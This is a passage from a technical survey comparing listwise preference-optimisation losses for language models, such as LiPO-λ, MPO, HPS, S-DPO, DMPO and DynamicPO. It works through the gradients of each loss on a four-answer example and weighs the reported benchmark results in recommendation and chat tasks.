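However, the difference also multiplies the score inside the exponential, and PRO's score is the average log-probability per token, which is negative. If all four averages are −1, D's exponent is −4 and B's is only −0.5, so the model's share for D is close to zero. The first choice then pushes B, C and D by −0.39, −0.35 and −0.09, so B gets the strongest push. Later choices correct this, because B should win the second. Over all three choices, B rises and D falls the most in both cases. But PRO's loss depends on the level of the scores as well as their differences, so its pushes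 don't sum to zero.

LiPO-λ, the method that Liu and colleagues recommend, keeps the logistic loss over all pairs and gives each pair a weight:

$$L=-\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\log\sigma(s_i-s_j),\qquad w_{ij}=\big|2^{q_i}-2^{q_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

Here $q_i$ is a quality label between 0 and 1, and $\tau_i$ is the answer's position in the list sorted by the model's current scores. The weight is how much the sum of discounted gains, which NDCG normalizes, would change if the two answers swapped positions.

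With ratings divided by 10 and the tie between A and B resolved in A's favour, the pair A and D has a weight of 0.452 and the pair A and B only 0.046. The net pushes on A, B, C and D are +0.127, 0.000, −0.080 and −0.048. A pushes B down slightly, and C and D push it up by the same amount. If the ratings were 9, 3, 2 and 1, B would get 42 per cent of the downward push. A loss based on order alone can't distinguish between these two cases.

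The weights also reduce the influence on training of prompts with no clear winner. Liu and colleagues give an example with one clearly ordered list of answers and one nearly tied list. The best and worst answers in the nearly tied list get about a fiftieth of the weight of those in the same positions in the clearly ordered list.

Because the weights depend on current positions, the loss can raise a worse answer more than a better one. If B's score were slightly above A's, B would be in first place, and its comparisons with C and D would get the large weights that A's have now. The pushes would be +0.053 on A and +0.057 on B, even though A should rank above B.

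### What the weights gain

Liu and colleagues tested LiPO-λ on summarising Reddit posts and answering questions from Anthropic's helpfulness data, using a 770-million-parameter T5 model and eight sampled answers per prompt. They trained DPO and SLiC on all pairs of answers from the same lists, so the methods differed only in their losses. The table shows how often PaLM 2 preferred the model's answer to the one in the dataset.

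| Loss | Summaries (%) | Dialogue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SLiC, all pairs | 67.2 | 42.1 |
| DPO, all pairs | 67.1 | 44.8 |
| Full Plackett–Luce | 67.1 | 43.3 |
| Softmax with label shares as targets | 58.6 | 28.9 |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3 | 47.9 |

The 95 per cent intervals extend about one point either way, so the lead on summaries could be due to chance, but the lead in dialogue probably is not. With an 11-billion-parameter model, LiPO-λ led DPO by 1.4 points on summaries and 1.0 in dialogue. Liu and colleagues label the Plackett–Luce row "PRO", but their version has no temperatures, so the comparison does not test whether temperatures help.

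Human raters chose LiPO-λ's summary as the best of three in 40 per cent of cases, DPO's in 19 and Plackett–Luce's in 16, with no winner in the rest. In dialogue the shares were 27, 20 and 20 per cent. Replacing either the rating part or the position part of the weight with a constant gave worse results on both datasets.

On OpenAssistant, where the lists have ranks but no ratings, LiPO-λ won 27.1 per cent of comparisons and DPO won 25.5 per cent. The validation set had 155 prompts, so the difference is two or three answers.

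In a later experiment, the weights appear to contribute less. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, propose PPA, which optimises NDCG itself. Like DRPO, PPA replaces sorting with a smooth approximation, but it doesn't shift the scores by rank. It computes a matrix of probabilities that each answer takes each position, rescales the matrix so that every row and column sums to one, and uses it to average the gains at each position.

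They also test a simpler approximation, ApproxNDCG, which estimates an answer's position by counting the answers that score higher:

$$\hat\tau_j=1+\sum_{i\neq j}\sigma\big(\alpha(s_i-s_j)\big)$$

With their setting of $\alpha=25$, only the gap between A and B in the example is narrow enough for a small change in score to affect the order. The pushes are +0.16 on A, −0.16 on B and practically zero on C and D, so B, the near-best answer, gets practically all the downward push. That push also practically disappears once A leads B by 0.4, when the order is clearly right.

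The training lists contained eight answers per prompt from UltraFeedback and a fine-tuned Llama model, and a reward model labelled them. The table gives win rates for Qwen2-0.5B against the same model before preference training. The average covers AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and two reward models, one of which had also labelled the training data.

| Method | AlpacaEval (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 58.0 | 57.1 |
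| DPO, all pairs | 57.2 | 58.7 |
| Full Plackett–Luce | 57.1 | 58.2 |
| LiPO-λ | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| SLiC | 61.0 | 59.7 |
| ApproxNDCG | 58.2 | 59.3 |
| PPA | 61.6 | 60.2 |

LiPO-λ's weights raised the average by less than 0.2 points over unweighted pairs, and SLiC, which has a constant margin and ignores the ratings, beat LiPO-λ by almost a point. PPA scored highest, but only half a point above SLiC, and the table has no error ranges. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, LiPO had beaten the all-pairs loss by 1.7 points with one model and 6.8 with another. Weighting pairs by quality seems to do no harm, but nobody has explained why the benefit varies so much.

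### Accepting more than one answer

LiPO-λ still treats B as worse than A in their shared pair. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, avoid that comparison by splitting the list into an accepted set $Y^+$, rated above the list's mean, and a rejected set, rated at or below it. Multi-Preference Optimization (MPO) then maximises the accepted answers' combined share of the softmax:

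$$L_{\text{MPO}}=-\log\frac{\sum_{i\in Y^+}e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_j}}$$

The example's mean rating is 5.75, so A and B are accepted and C and D are rejected. The pushes are +0.105 on each of A and B, −0.178 on C and −0.032 on D. When only one answer is accepted, this loss is the same as the top-one loss.

W-MPO, the weighted version, adds a bonus to each score equal to $\alpha_w$ times the distance between the answer's rating and the mean rating. With a bonus of 0.5 per rating point, D's push grows to −0.091 and C's shrinks to −0.067. For rejected answers, the bonus has the same effect as a margin written as a shift in scores, because worse answers get a larger bonus and so a harder push. Among accepted answers, better ones get a larger bonus, so A's push (+0.099) is now larger than B's (+0.060).

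The main text gives that formula, but the detailed algorithm in the appendix uses the signed difference from the mean. D's score then gets a penalty instead of a bonus, and its push is −0.0009, about a hundredth of what the main formula gives. The worst answers matter most under one formula and least under the other, so anyone reimplementing the method needs to check which one the published code uses.

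Splitting at the mean can also reject good answers. In a list rated 9, 8, 8 and 7, the mean is 8, so only the answer rated 9 is accepted. When training on freshly sampled answers, Gupta and colleagues reduced this risk by generating five answers per prompt, accepting the top two, rejecting the bottom two and dropping the middle one.

They trained two base models on UltraFeedback's existing answers and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

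| Method | Mistral 7B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.6 | 16.9 |
| InfoNCA (soft targets) | 14.8 | 15.9 |
| MPO, one accepted answer | 15.2 | 17.3 |
| MPO | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| W-MPO | 20.3 | 20.1 |

The third and fourth rows are directly relevant to how to treat good rejected answers. Accepting several answers instead of one improved the win rate by 3.2 points with Mistral and 1.1 with Llama. Weighting the answers then added a little under two points with each model. On Arena-Hard, however, W-MPO and DPO scored about the same, with 12.8 and 12.7 on Mistral and 18.5 each on Llama.

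With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and freshly sampled answers, MPO's lead over DPO was wider, with a length-controlled win rate of 49.0 against 40.3 per cent on AlpacaEval 2. Gupta and colleagues copied that DPO figure from the SimPO paper instead of training DPO on their own sampled answers, so part of the lead may come from better training data.

### Concentrating on the best rejected answers

Hard Preference Sampling (HPS) gives the most weight to the rejected answers that MPO would tend to accept. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), who are concerned with harmful answers, criticize the Plackett–Luce loss for giving all rejected answers equal weight in the softmax, although some are more informative than others.

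The gradients of the full Plackett–Luce loss don't support this complaint. In the four-answer example, the loss pushes B, C and D by −0.048, −0.316 and −0.240. Even at the start of training, when all scores are equal, the pushes differ because the answers have different ranks. They depend on the current scores and the ranking, but not on rated quality. The complaint better fits the top-one loss, which HPS starts from and which gives all rejected answers the same push when their scores are equal.

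The other complaint is sound, because the Plackett–Luce loss teaches the model to prefer a harmful answer to a more harmful one. At the start of training, it also raises the score of the second-best of four answers, which is a mistake if only the best answer is safe.

HPS gives each rejected answer a weight that grows exponentially with its reward:

$$L_{\text{HPS}}=-\log\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+(K-1)\sum_{j\neq A}w_j\,e^{s_j}},\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{\gamma q_j}}{\sum_{k\neq A}e^{\gamma q_k}}$$

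With halved ratings and $\gamma=1$, the weights on B, C and D are 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02, and the pushes are −0.658, −0.066 and −0.002. B accounts for 91 per cent of the total push, compared with 65 per cent under the top-one loss.

To save computation, Zou and colleagues use these probabilities to draw one rejected answer per prompt instead of processing the whole list. Training took 64 GPU-hours, about the same as ordinary DPO, compared with 168 for the full Plackett–Luce loss.

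Zou and colleagues generated 100 answers per prompt and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The DPO baseline pairs the best answer with the worst, so it differs from HPS mainly in which rejected answer the model is trained on. The table shows results on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. The gap is the difference in log-probability ratio between the preferred and rejected answers, without the factor $\beta$. The reward comes from a model that they did not use in training.

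| Loss | Gap | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full Plackett–Luce | −0.80 | 0.430 |
| DPO, best and worst | 0.35 | 0.431 |
| HPS | 2.72 | 0.430 |

Zou and colleagues tested HPS on two datasets with five definitions of the score, and it had the widest gap in nine of the ten cases. They interpret a wider gap as a sign of less harmful output, but the gap is calculated from the probabilities of existing answers, not from what the model writes. The reward for what the model writes was practically the same for all three losses.

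Their other evaluations are more favourable to HPS. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, HPS's answers beat DPO's in 59 per cent of comparisons on this dataset, lost in 14 per cent and tied in the rest. On a safety dataset, HPS won 56 per cent and lost 11 per cent. Twenty people rated answers to 30 prompts and gave HPS an average of 3.93 out of 5, DPO 3.82 and Plackett–Luce 3.69.

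These results are difficult to attribute to hard rejected answers alone, because $\gamma$ rose from −5 to 5 during training. A negative $\gamma$ favours the lowest-rated answers. At $\gamma=-1$, for example, the method would draw D 86 per cent of the time. Training therefore moved from easy comparisons to hard ones, and that order may also have helped.

Zou and colleagues also prove an upper bound on HPS's estimation error that grows in proportion to the number of answers $n$, while their bound for Plackett–Luce grows with $n^2$. These bounds don't show that HPS's actual error is smaller.

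### Soft targets

Instead of weighting comparisons, InfoNCA, a method from 2024, gives every answer a target share, as ListNet does. Gupta and colleagues describe its targets as a softmax of the ratings:

$$L_{\text{soft}}=-\sum_i t_i\log p_i,\qquad t_i=\frac{e^{q_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/\alpha}},\qquad \text{push on } i=t_i-p_i$$

The listwise version of DPO in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* has the same loss and push. Dividing the example's ratings by 2 gives exponents of 4.5, 4, 2.5 and 0.5.

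| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target share | 0.568 | 0.345 | 0.077 | 0.010 |
| Current share | 0.395 | 0.395 | 0.178 | 0.032 |
| Push | +0.173 | −0.050 | −0.101 | −0.022 |

The push on B is small because B's current share is only slightly above its target. C's share is more than double its target, so C gets the strongest downward push. The push on an answer stops when its share reaches the target and turns upward if the share falls below it. If the ratings were 9, 3, 2 and 1, B's target would drop to 0.045 and its push would be −0.350.

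When every push is zero, the scores satisfy $s_i=q_i/\alpha+c$, so A leads B by 0.5 and D by 4. Rating margins of 0.5 per point require at least these gaps, but the soft-target loss also narrows gaps that are too wide. Gupta and colleagues call this endpoint suboptimal because it fixes the ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the reference model's, not the trained model's probabilities themselves. But that ratio is optimal under the objective behind DPO if the scaled ratings are the rewards.

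The targets depend heavily on $\alpha$. At $\alpha=5$, they are flatter: 0.405, 0.332, 0.182 and 0.082. D's target is well above its current share, so the loss raises D, the worst answer, by 0.049, more than it raises A, the best. At $\alpha=1$, A's target is 0.721 and D's is nearly zero. InfoNCA therefore depends on a consistent rating scale, whereas MPO uses the ratings only to divide the list.

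Flat targets may also explain why the softmax loss performed so badly in Liu and colleagues' comparison. They used average win probabilities as labels and divided each by the sum of the labels, which is always 4 for eight answers. An answer certain to beat all seven others would have a label of 0.9375 and a target of only 0.234, so the loss pushes the best answer's share toward a value below a quarter. Their own explanation is that the softmax loss suits lists with few relevant items, such as clicks on search results, and not lists of plausible answers. Under either explanation, their result doesn't count against soft targets with a well-chosen $\alpha$.

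In Gupta and colleagues' comparison, InfoNCA scored one or two points below DPO on AlpacaEval 2. The listwise DPO paper reports that its method beat DPO on a different kind of test, the average accuracy on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. After training on UltraFeedback, the method scored 46.2 per cent with Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 43.7 for DPO, and 63.3 with Llama-3-8B, compared with 58.4 for DPO.

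That method also mixes targets from four criteria, such as helpfulness and honesty. If one criterion favours answer A and another favours answer B, both answers keep a substantial share of the target. But mixing was not the main source of the gain. With the 1B model, targets from any single criterion already gave 45.5 to 45.8 per cent. The paper doesn't compare its method with another listwise loss, so the advantage over DPO could come from using more answers rather than the soft targets.

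### Hard answers and good answers

The table compares how the methods treat B when it is a good answer and when it is a poor one. The ratings are 9, 8, 5 and 1 in the first column and 9, 3, 2 and 1 in the second. The scores are the same in both. The last column gives the push on D for the first set of ratings. PRO, HPS and the soft targets use halved ratings, and W-MPO adds 0.5 per point of distance from the mean. Sizes can be compared only within a row, because each loss has its own scale.

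| Method | B, rated 8 | B, rated 3 | D, rated 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO | +0.123 | −0.457 | −0.065 |
| LiPO-λ | 0.000 | −0.111 | −0.048 |
| MPO | +0.105 | −0.395 | −0.032 |
| W-MPO | +0.060 | −0.087 | −0.091 |
| HPS, $\gamma=1$ | −0.658 | −0.510 | −0.002 |
| Soft targets | −0.050 | −0.350 | −0.022 |

HPS is the only method that pushes B down harder when B is good, because it defines a hard answer as one with a high reward, close to that of the preferred answer. More often, "hard" means that the model gives a rejected answer a high score. B is hard in both senses in the first list, but only in the second sense when it is rated 3. In the soft-target push, $t_i-p_i$, a high score increases the downward push and a high rating reduces it.

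Whether HPS's emphasis is a mistake depends on what the ratings mean. In a safety dataset, the second-best answer may give only slightly less dangerous instructions than the third, and a user shouldn't receive either. The second-best may also be the harmful answer that the model is most likely to give. In a list of helpful answers, the second-best may be one that most users would accept. Zhao and colleagues argue that using such answers as negatives lowers the quality of the model's output, and MPO's gain from accepting more than one answer is consistent with their argument.

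The HPS experiments don't contradict this, because their DPO baseline used only the worst of 100 answers. HPS's better results show that a more informative rejected answer helps, but not that training should push down the best rejected answer. A fairer test would compare HPS with MPO or soft targets on the same lists, once with an acceptable second-best answer and once with a harmful one.

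## How many rejected answers help

Most experiments on adding rejected answers come from recommendation, where such answers are very easy to produce. The prompt contains the items a user has chosen so far and a list of candidates. The preferred answer is the title of the item the user chose next, and the rejected answers are random titles from the rest of the catalogue. The usual measure is HitRatio@1, the share of test cases in which the model picks the right title. With the usual 20 wrong candidates, random guessing would score about 0.05.

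### Three ways to combine them

With $n$ rejected answers, Chen and colleagues write S-DPO, the top-one loss, as

$$L_{\text{S-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(-\log\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\,s_j-s_A}\Big)$$

DMPO, which Bai and colleagues proposed in 2024, first averages the scores of the rejected answers and then compares A with the average:

$$L_{\text{DMPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(s_A-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_j\Big)$$

*MPPO* drops the reference model and scores an answer by $a$, the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which lies between 0 and 1. Its recommended form adds up the gaps of several pairs inside one logistic function:

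$$L_{\text{MPPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(n\,a_A-\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j\Big)$$

S-DPO and DMPO are both identical to DPO when there is one rejected answer, but they divide the downward push differently when there are more. DMPO gives every rejected answer the same push, $-\frac1n\sigma(\bar s-s_A)$, where $\bar s$ is the average rejected score. In the four-answer example, this push is −0.083 for each of B, C and D. The table shows what happens to B, the answer tied with A, when 16 more answers as poor as D are added.

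| Loss | Push on B, 3 rejected | Push on B, 19 rejected | B's share of the downward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs with A | −0.500 | −0.500 | 56% → 24% |
| S-DPO | −0.395 | −0.260 | 65% → 35% |
| DMPO | −0.083 | −0.005 | 33% → 5% |

B's share falls under all three losses, but by far the most under DMPO. Averaging also lets a very low score for one rejected answer make up for a high score for another. If the list again has only three rejected answers and D's score drops to −20 while the other scores stay the same, DMPO's loss is only 0.0007, although the model still doesn't separate A from B. The S-DPO loss is 0.90, because its sum of exponentials stays large until every rejected answer scores well below the preferred one.

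MPPO's merged loss has a similar weakness. If A and B both have an average token probability of 0.5, every rejected answer with a probability near zero adds almost 0.5 to the total inside the logistic function. With 18 such answers, the total is so large that the loss hardly pushes B. But when the loss does push, it pushes likely answers harder. A change in the average log-probability of answer $j$ changes $a_j$ in proportion to $a_j$, so an answer with an average token probability of 0.4 gets eight times the push of one with 0.05.

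### Scaling to 19 rejected titles

Chen and colleagues first compared one rejected title with three. On Goodreads, a dataset of books, DPO scored 0.6381 with one rejected title and 0.6628 with three separate pairs, while S-DPO scored 0.6661 with the same three titles. Most of the gain therefore came from the extra titles rather than the softmax. S-DPO's lead was larger on MovieLens, where it scored 0.5263 against 0.4947 for both versions of DPO. However, these scores are consistent with a test set of 95 cases, so the lead would be three cases. On LastFM, a music dataset, S-DPO kept improving up to 15 rejected titles, the most tested.

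Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, extended the test to 19 titles and all three losses. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and measured HitRatio@1 on LastFM. The last row adds DynamicPO, their method for selecting among the rejected titles.

| Rejected titles | DMPO | MPPO | S-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result | 0.6332 (with 3) | 0.6922 (with 5) | 0.6754 (with 19) |
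| 19 | 0.5936 | 0.6649 | 0.6754 |
| 19, with DynamicPO | 0.6854 | 0.7010 | 0.6842 |

DMPO scored 0.6218 with one title, peaked with three and dropped to 0.5847 with 15, while its training loss kept falling. MPPO was still close to its peak with eight titles and declined less than DMPO after that. S-DPO rose from 0.6389 with one title to 0.6754 with 19, without a visible drop.

Two comparisons in the experiment happen to show how noisy the scores are. DMPO and S-DPO are the same loss when there is only one rejected title, yet they scored 0.6218 and 0.6389. MPPO with 15 titles scored 0.6597 on one type of GPU and 0.6745 on another. Chance or small differences in set-up can therefore change a score by about 1.5 points. DMPO's collapse is much larger than that. MPPO's decline of 2.7 points and S-DPO's rise of 3.7 are probably real, but the evidence for them is weaker.

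### How easy titles crowd out close ones

Hu and colleagues explain the collapse by sorting the rejected titles into well-separated titles, whose log-probability is much lower than the preferred title's, and boundary titles, whose log-probability is similar or higher. The model is therefore still likely to confuse boundary titles with the right answer. Supervised fine-tuning has already taught the model to reject most random titles, and early in DMPO training only 6.3 per cent were on the boundary, roughly one in a list of 15.

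With so few boundary titles, the average gradient comes almost entirely from the well-separated ones, so the model lowers the loss by making unlikely titles even less likely, with little effect from the few difficult comparisons. The share of boundary titles rose during training from 6.3 to 7.6 per cent, although the method should have reduced it by separating the titles. The change is small and depends on a rough cut-off at equal log-probability.

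They suggest that S-DPO holds up better because it gives less weight to titles the model has already separated. This can't be true at the start of training, when all scores are zero and S-DPO weights the rejected titles equally, as DMPO does. S-DPO's scores measure change from the reference model, so a title to which the reference model gave a very low probability starts with the same score as a close competitor. The two losses diverge only once the scores have spread. DMPO can then make up for no progress on one title with a large drop in another's score, which S-DPO doesn't allow.

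### Selecting titles and adjusting β

DynamicPO reselects which rejected titles to use at every training step. If the model gives any of them a higher log-probability than the preferred title, the method uses only those. Otherwise, it sorts the rejected titles into three clusters by log-probability and keeps the cluster with the highest average. It keeps an average of 3.4 out of 15 rejected titles.

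It then sets a separate $\beta$ for each selected title. Write $\delta_p$ for the preferred title's log-probability minus the selected title's, and $\delta_n$ for the selected title's minus the average of the easy ones:

$$\beta=\beta_0\left(1+\alpha\tanh\frac{\delta_p-\delta_n-\gamma}{|\delta_p|+|\delta_n|}\right)$$

Here $\beta_0=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\gamma=6$, so $\beta$ stays between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose the preferred title has a log-probability of −4, the selected one −5 and the easy ones an average of −15. Then $\delta_p=1$, $\delta_n=10$ and $\beta=0.56$.

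A low $\beta$ is meant to let the model move further from the reference model on difficult titles, but $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient. In a single DPO pair at the start of training, reducing $\beta$ from 1 to 0.56 shrinks the gradient on the log-probability from 0.50 to 0.28, although the gradient also takes longer to fade. Hu and colleagues say that the effect of the adjustment is not yet fully understood.

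The adjustment of $\beta$ contributes little to DynamicPO's gains. With 15 rejected titles, DynamicPO raised DMPO's score on LastFM from 0.5848 to 0.6661. It still reached 0.6593 without the adjustment, but only 0.5884 with the adjustment and no selection of rejected titles. A fixed rule that kept the three most probable rejected titles scored 0.6492. The gains were also large on Goodreads (0.5349 to 0.6728) and on Steam, a dataset of video games (0.6383 to 0.6990).

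These comparisons somewhat overstate DynamicPO's advantage, because plain DMPO performs close to its worst with 15 titles. DMPO scored 0.6332 with its best number of titles, still clearly below the 0.6854 that the selected version scored with 19. For MPPO and S-DPO, the improvement over their best results was less than one point, well within the differences between repeated runs.

### Larger pools and better choices

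Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, increase the number of rejected answers with little extra computation. Their method, NAPO, reuses rejected titles from other users in the same training batch, along with the log-probabilities the model has already computed for them. A small conventional recommender finds users with similar histories, and NAPO shares titles only among those users. If each user starts with three rejected titles and takes those of ten others, the loss contains 33 rejected titles.

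The loss is S-DPO's softmax with an added margin and with plain log-probabilities instead of ratios to the reference model. The small recommender also estimates the confidence that the user would reject each title, and the margin grows with the average confidence in the batch. This emphasis is the opposite of DynamicPO's. A title close to the user's taste lowers the margin because it might not be a bad recommendation.

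Adding shared titles to S-DPO raised its score from 0.6661 to 0.7408 on Goodreads and from 0.6448 to 0.6857 on LastFM. The complete method, NAPO, scored only slightly higher, at 0.7458 and 0.6961, so sharing accounts for most of the gain. Ding and colleagues saw no further gain at 33 effective titles. NAPO with one sampled title per user, plus the shared ones, beat S-DPO with 15 sampled titles.

*Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found an even lower limit for models that answer questions about images. Its method, MISP-DPO, keeps the text of the answer fixed and varies the image. It uses the top-one loss to make a correct description more probable given its own image than given several wrong images. Results peaked at three wrong images, and using five lowered the score on HallusionBench, a test of visual and factual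 errors.

The choice of images mattered more than having three of them. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, ordinary DPO on text pairs reduced the hallucination rate on another benchmark, MMHal-Bench, from 51.0 to 37.5 per cent. Adding three random images reduced it to 36.5 per cent, and adding three selected ones reduced it to 32.3. The selection favours images that differ from the correct one in several distinct ways, such as a different object or layout. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this selection gave better results on all five benchmarks than choosing the three images most similar to the correct one. An image that looks similar may still be easy for the model to distinguish from the correct one. DynamicPO instead measures difficulty by the model's own probabilities.

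### Lists with several good answers

Recommendation data often contains several good answers. For example, a user may like five of the films on a list. *Mult-DPO* (Zhu, Steck and colleagues, 2026) requires every good answer to rank above every bad one, with no order inside either group. The exact Plackett–Luce probability of this event, which POLPO also uses, is a sum over all orders of the good answers, which has $k!$ terms for $k$ good answers. A more efficient formula has $2^k$ terms.

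Mult-DPO replaces the sum with a simpler event. It imagines $k$ independent draws from the softmax over the whole list and asks for the probability that each good answer comes up exactly once. Up to a constant, the loss is

$$L_{\text{Mult}}=-\sum_{i\in Y^+}\log p_i$$

$$\text{push on a good answer}=1-k\,p_i,\qquad \text{push on a bad answer}=-k\,p_j$$

where $Y^+$ is the set of good answers. If A and B count as good in the four-answer example, the exact probability is 0.516 and the substitute gives 0.312. The substitute is never larger than the exact probability, so the loss is an upper bound on the exact loss. The bound is tighter when the bad answers have high scores. With one good answer, the two are equal and Mult-DPO is S-DPO.

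Mult-DPO's pushes are +0.210 on A and on B, −0.355 on C and −0.065 on D, twice those of Gupta and colleagues' MPO. The two methods differ when the good answers have unequal scores. If B's score fell to 0, MPO would push A up by 0.205 and B by only 0.075, which favours the answer that already scores higher. Mult-DPO would push B up by 0.613 and A slightly down, because its target gives each good answer an equal share.

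Zhu and colleagues tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured NDCG over the top five recommendations from the full catalogue.

| Loss | Goodreads | MovieLens | Reddit conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 0.087 | 0.056 | 0.092 |
| DMPO | 0.093 | 0.056 | 0.098 |
| S-DPO | 0.118 | 0.063 | 0.104 |
| All good–bad pairs | 0.125 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Mult-DPO | 0.129 | 0.075 | 0.137 |

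The standard errors are between 0.002 and 0.0035, so Mult-DPO's lead over the pairwise loss on Goodreads could be due to chance, but its lead on the Reddit data is clear. BigRec, a baseline without preference training, scored 0.123 on the Reddit data. DPO, DMPO, S-DPO and the pairwise loss all did worse, perhaps because the first three use only one good answer where the data has several.

An extension handles more than two levels of quality by applying the same loss level by level. With one answer per level, this extension becomes the full Plackett–Luce loss. On MovieLens, using four levels based on ratings raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's score from 0.065 to 0.073.

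### The computing cost

The table counts how many answers the trained model must process for a prompt with $K$ answers, since this takes nearly all of the training compute. The reference model, if there is one, processes the same number, but its results never change, so a trainer can compute them once and store them.

| Training format | Answers processed | $K=4$ | $K=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 2 | 2 | 2 |
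| One list | $K$ | 4 | 16 |
| A with each rejected answer, as separate examples | $2(K-1)$ | 6 | 30 |
| All pairs, as separate examples | $K(K-1)$ | 12 | 240 |

If each answer's score is reused, the last two formats need only as much computation as one list. DynamicPO has to score every title before it can select any, so it doesn't reduce the number of model runs. It added 0.85 per cent to DMPO's average training time.

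Memory is often the tighter limit. The push on each answer depends on the scores of the others, so a simple implementation keeps the intermediate results for the whole list until it has computed the loss. Separate pairs need only two answers in memory at a time. On Ding and colleagues' GPUs, S-DPO could fit no more than 15 rejected titles, and NAPO, which has no reference model, could fit 19 before sharing. A trainer can avoid the limit by first computing all the scores and pushes without storing intermediate results. It then processes the answers again one at a time, using the pushes as weights. This requires an extra forward pass for each answer.

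Long lists need much less extra computation when the candidates are short titles than when they are longer answers. Zhu and colleagues point out that a trainer can process the prompt once and reuse the result for every candidate. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and titles of 10 tokens, a pair then takes 1,020 tokens and a list of 16 takes 1,160, or 14 per cent more. With a prompt of 100 tokens and answers of 500, a pair takes 1,100 tokens and a list of 16 takes 8,100, more than seven times as many.

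### From titles to long answers

All the scaling results above except those from MISP-DPO come from recommendation. *MPPO* reports a small test on free-form text, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback with one preferred answer and three rejected ones per prompt. The table compares several losses built on the same score, the geometric mean of the token probabilities. MT-Bench rates answers from 1 to 10, and Arena-Hard gives the win rate against a GPT-4 model.

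| Form of the loss | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 4.62 | 3.3 |
| Pointwise, fitting each rating | 4.43 | 13.1 |
| One pair | 5.96 | 19.1 |
| Best answer against three, merged | 6.16 | 21.6 |
| Best answer against three, separate pairs | 5.84 | 5.1 |
| All six pairs, separate | 5.72 | 14.6 |
| Full Plackett–Luce | 5.87 | 5.4 |

The paper concludes that pairwise losses beat pointwise and listwise ones, but the results clearly support this only for the merged form and the single pair. When the same three rejected answers were used in separate pairs, the pairwise loss did slightly worse than the listwise loss on both benchmarks. Going from one rejected answer to three raised the Arena-Hard result by 2.5 points with the merged form and lowered it by 14 points with separate pairs.

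The scale of the scores may explain much of this. Because $a$ lies between 0 and 1, a gap can't exceed 1, and the push on the score in a separate pair never drops below 0.27. The merged loss multiplies the average gap by three, so its push can drop to 0.05. The separate loss therefore still pushes hard when the scores are already far apart, and average token probabilities ended up about 0.05 lower with it. A larger multiplier on the gaps might have made the separate and listwise forms work better, but the experiments varied only the learning rate.

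In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the all-pairs loss also beat DPO trained on one pair per prompt, which suggests that more rejected answers help. But the all-pairs loss ranks the rejected answers against each other too, so the gain may not come only from having more of them.

The mechanism behind DMPO's collapse should carry over to answers sampled from a language model, since it follows from the formula, but the collapse will probably begin at a different number of rejected answers. Random titles are mostly easy to reject, while eight samples from one model to the same prompt are usually all plausible, so close competitors should make up a larger part of the list. Lists that mix in answers from much weaker models would be more like the recommendation data.

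S-DPO's resistance is also less certain for chat models, because Chen and colleagues used $\beta=1$ and chat training often uses 0.1 or less. A smaller $\beta$ brings the scores closer together, so the softmax divides the downward push more evenly among the rejected answers. If the scores in the four-answer example were a twentieth of their size, B's share of the push would be 35 per cent instead of 65. Long answers partly offset this, because their log-probability ratios add up over more tokens.

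DynamicPO and NAPO would both need changes. DynamicPO compares total log-probabilities. When answers vary in length, these totals mostly reflect length, so DynamicPO's clusters would tend to collect the shortest rejected answers. NAPO's sharing of rejected answers works because the same song title is a possible answer for many users. But an essay on tax law is no use as a rejected answer to a question about cooking, because the model would hardly ever rank it above a good answer.

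## Rejected answers that are nearly as good as the best

A rejected answer can be close to the preferred one in quality or in wording. If the two are about equally good, the recorded order may be wrong, and the loss may then lower the probability of the better answer. If they share most of their text, the order can still be clear, but lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other's too.

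Suppose A and B in the four-answer example both give advice about a medicine. If B gives the same advice in other words, the loss should barely push their scores apart. If B copies A but recommends 50 milligrams instead of 5, the loss should push their scores far apart, though an automatic judge may still rate them 9 and 8. Most remedies penalize B less in both cases, which is a drawback when a few words make B much worse than A.

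### How often the order is uncertain

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, generated five answers per prompt with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and scored them with a reward model. The best and worst answers were usually far apart, with a median difference of 17.9 points. The smallest model wrote the worst answer in 80 per cent of the lists. But 444 of the 3,854 complete lists (11.5 per cent) contained an exact tie.

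Rounding explains some of these ties. The reward model ran in bfloat16, a number format whose values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rewards of 18.03 and 17.98 would both round to 18.

Haldar and colleagues then removed every list with a tie or with two neighbouring answers less than half a point apart, which is about 3 per cent of the usual distance between best and worst. This removed 41 per cent of the lists and left 2,279. Filtering is simple, but it discards a whole list because of one doubtful pair. It also discards the list with the wrong dose if the reward model fails to penalise the error.

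### A margin on a tied pair

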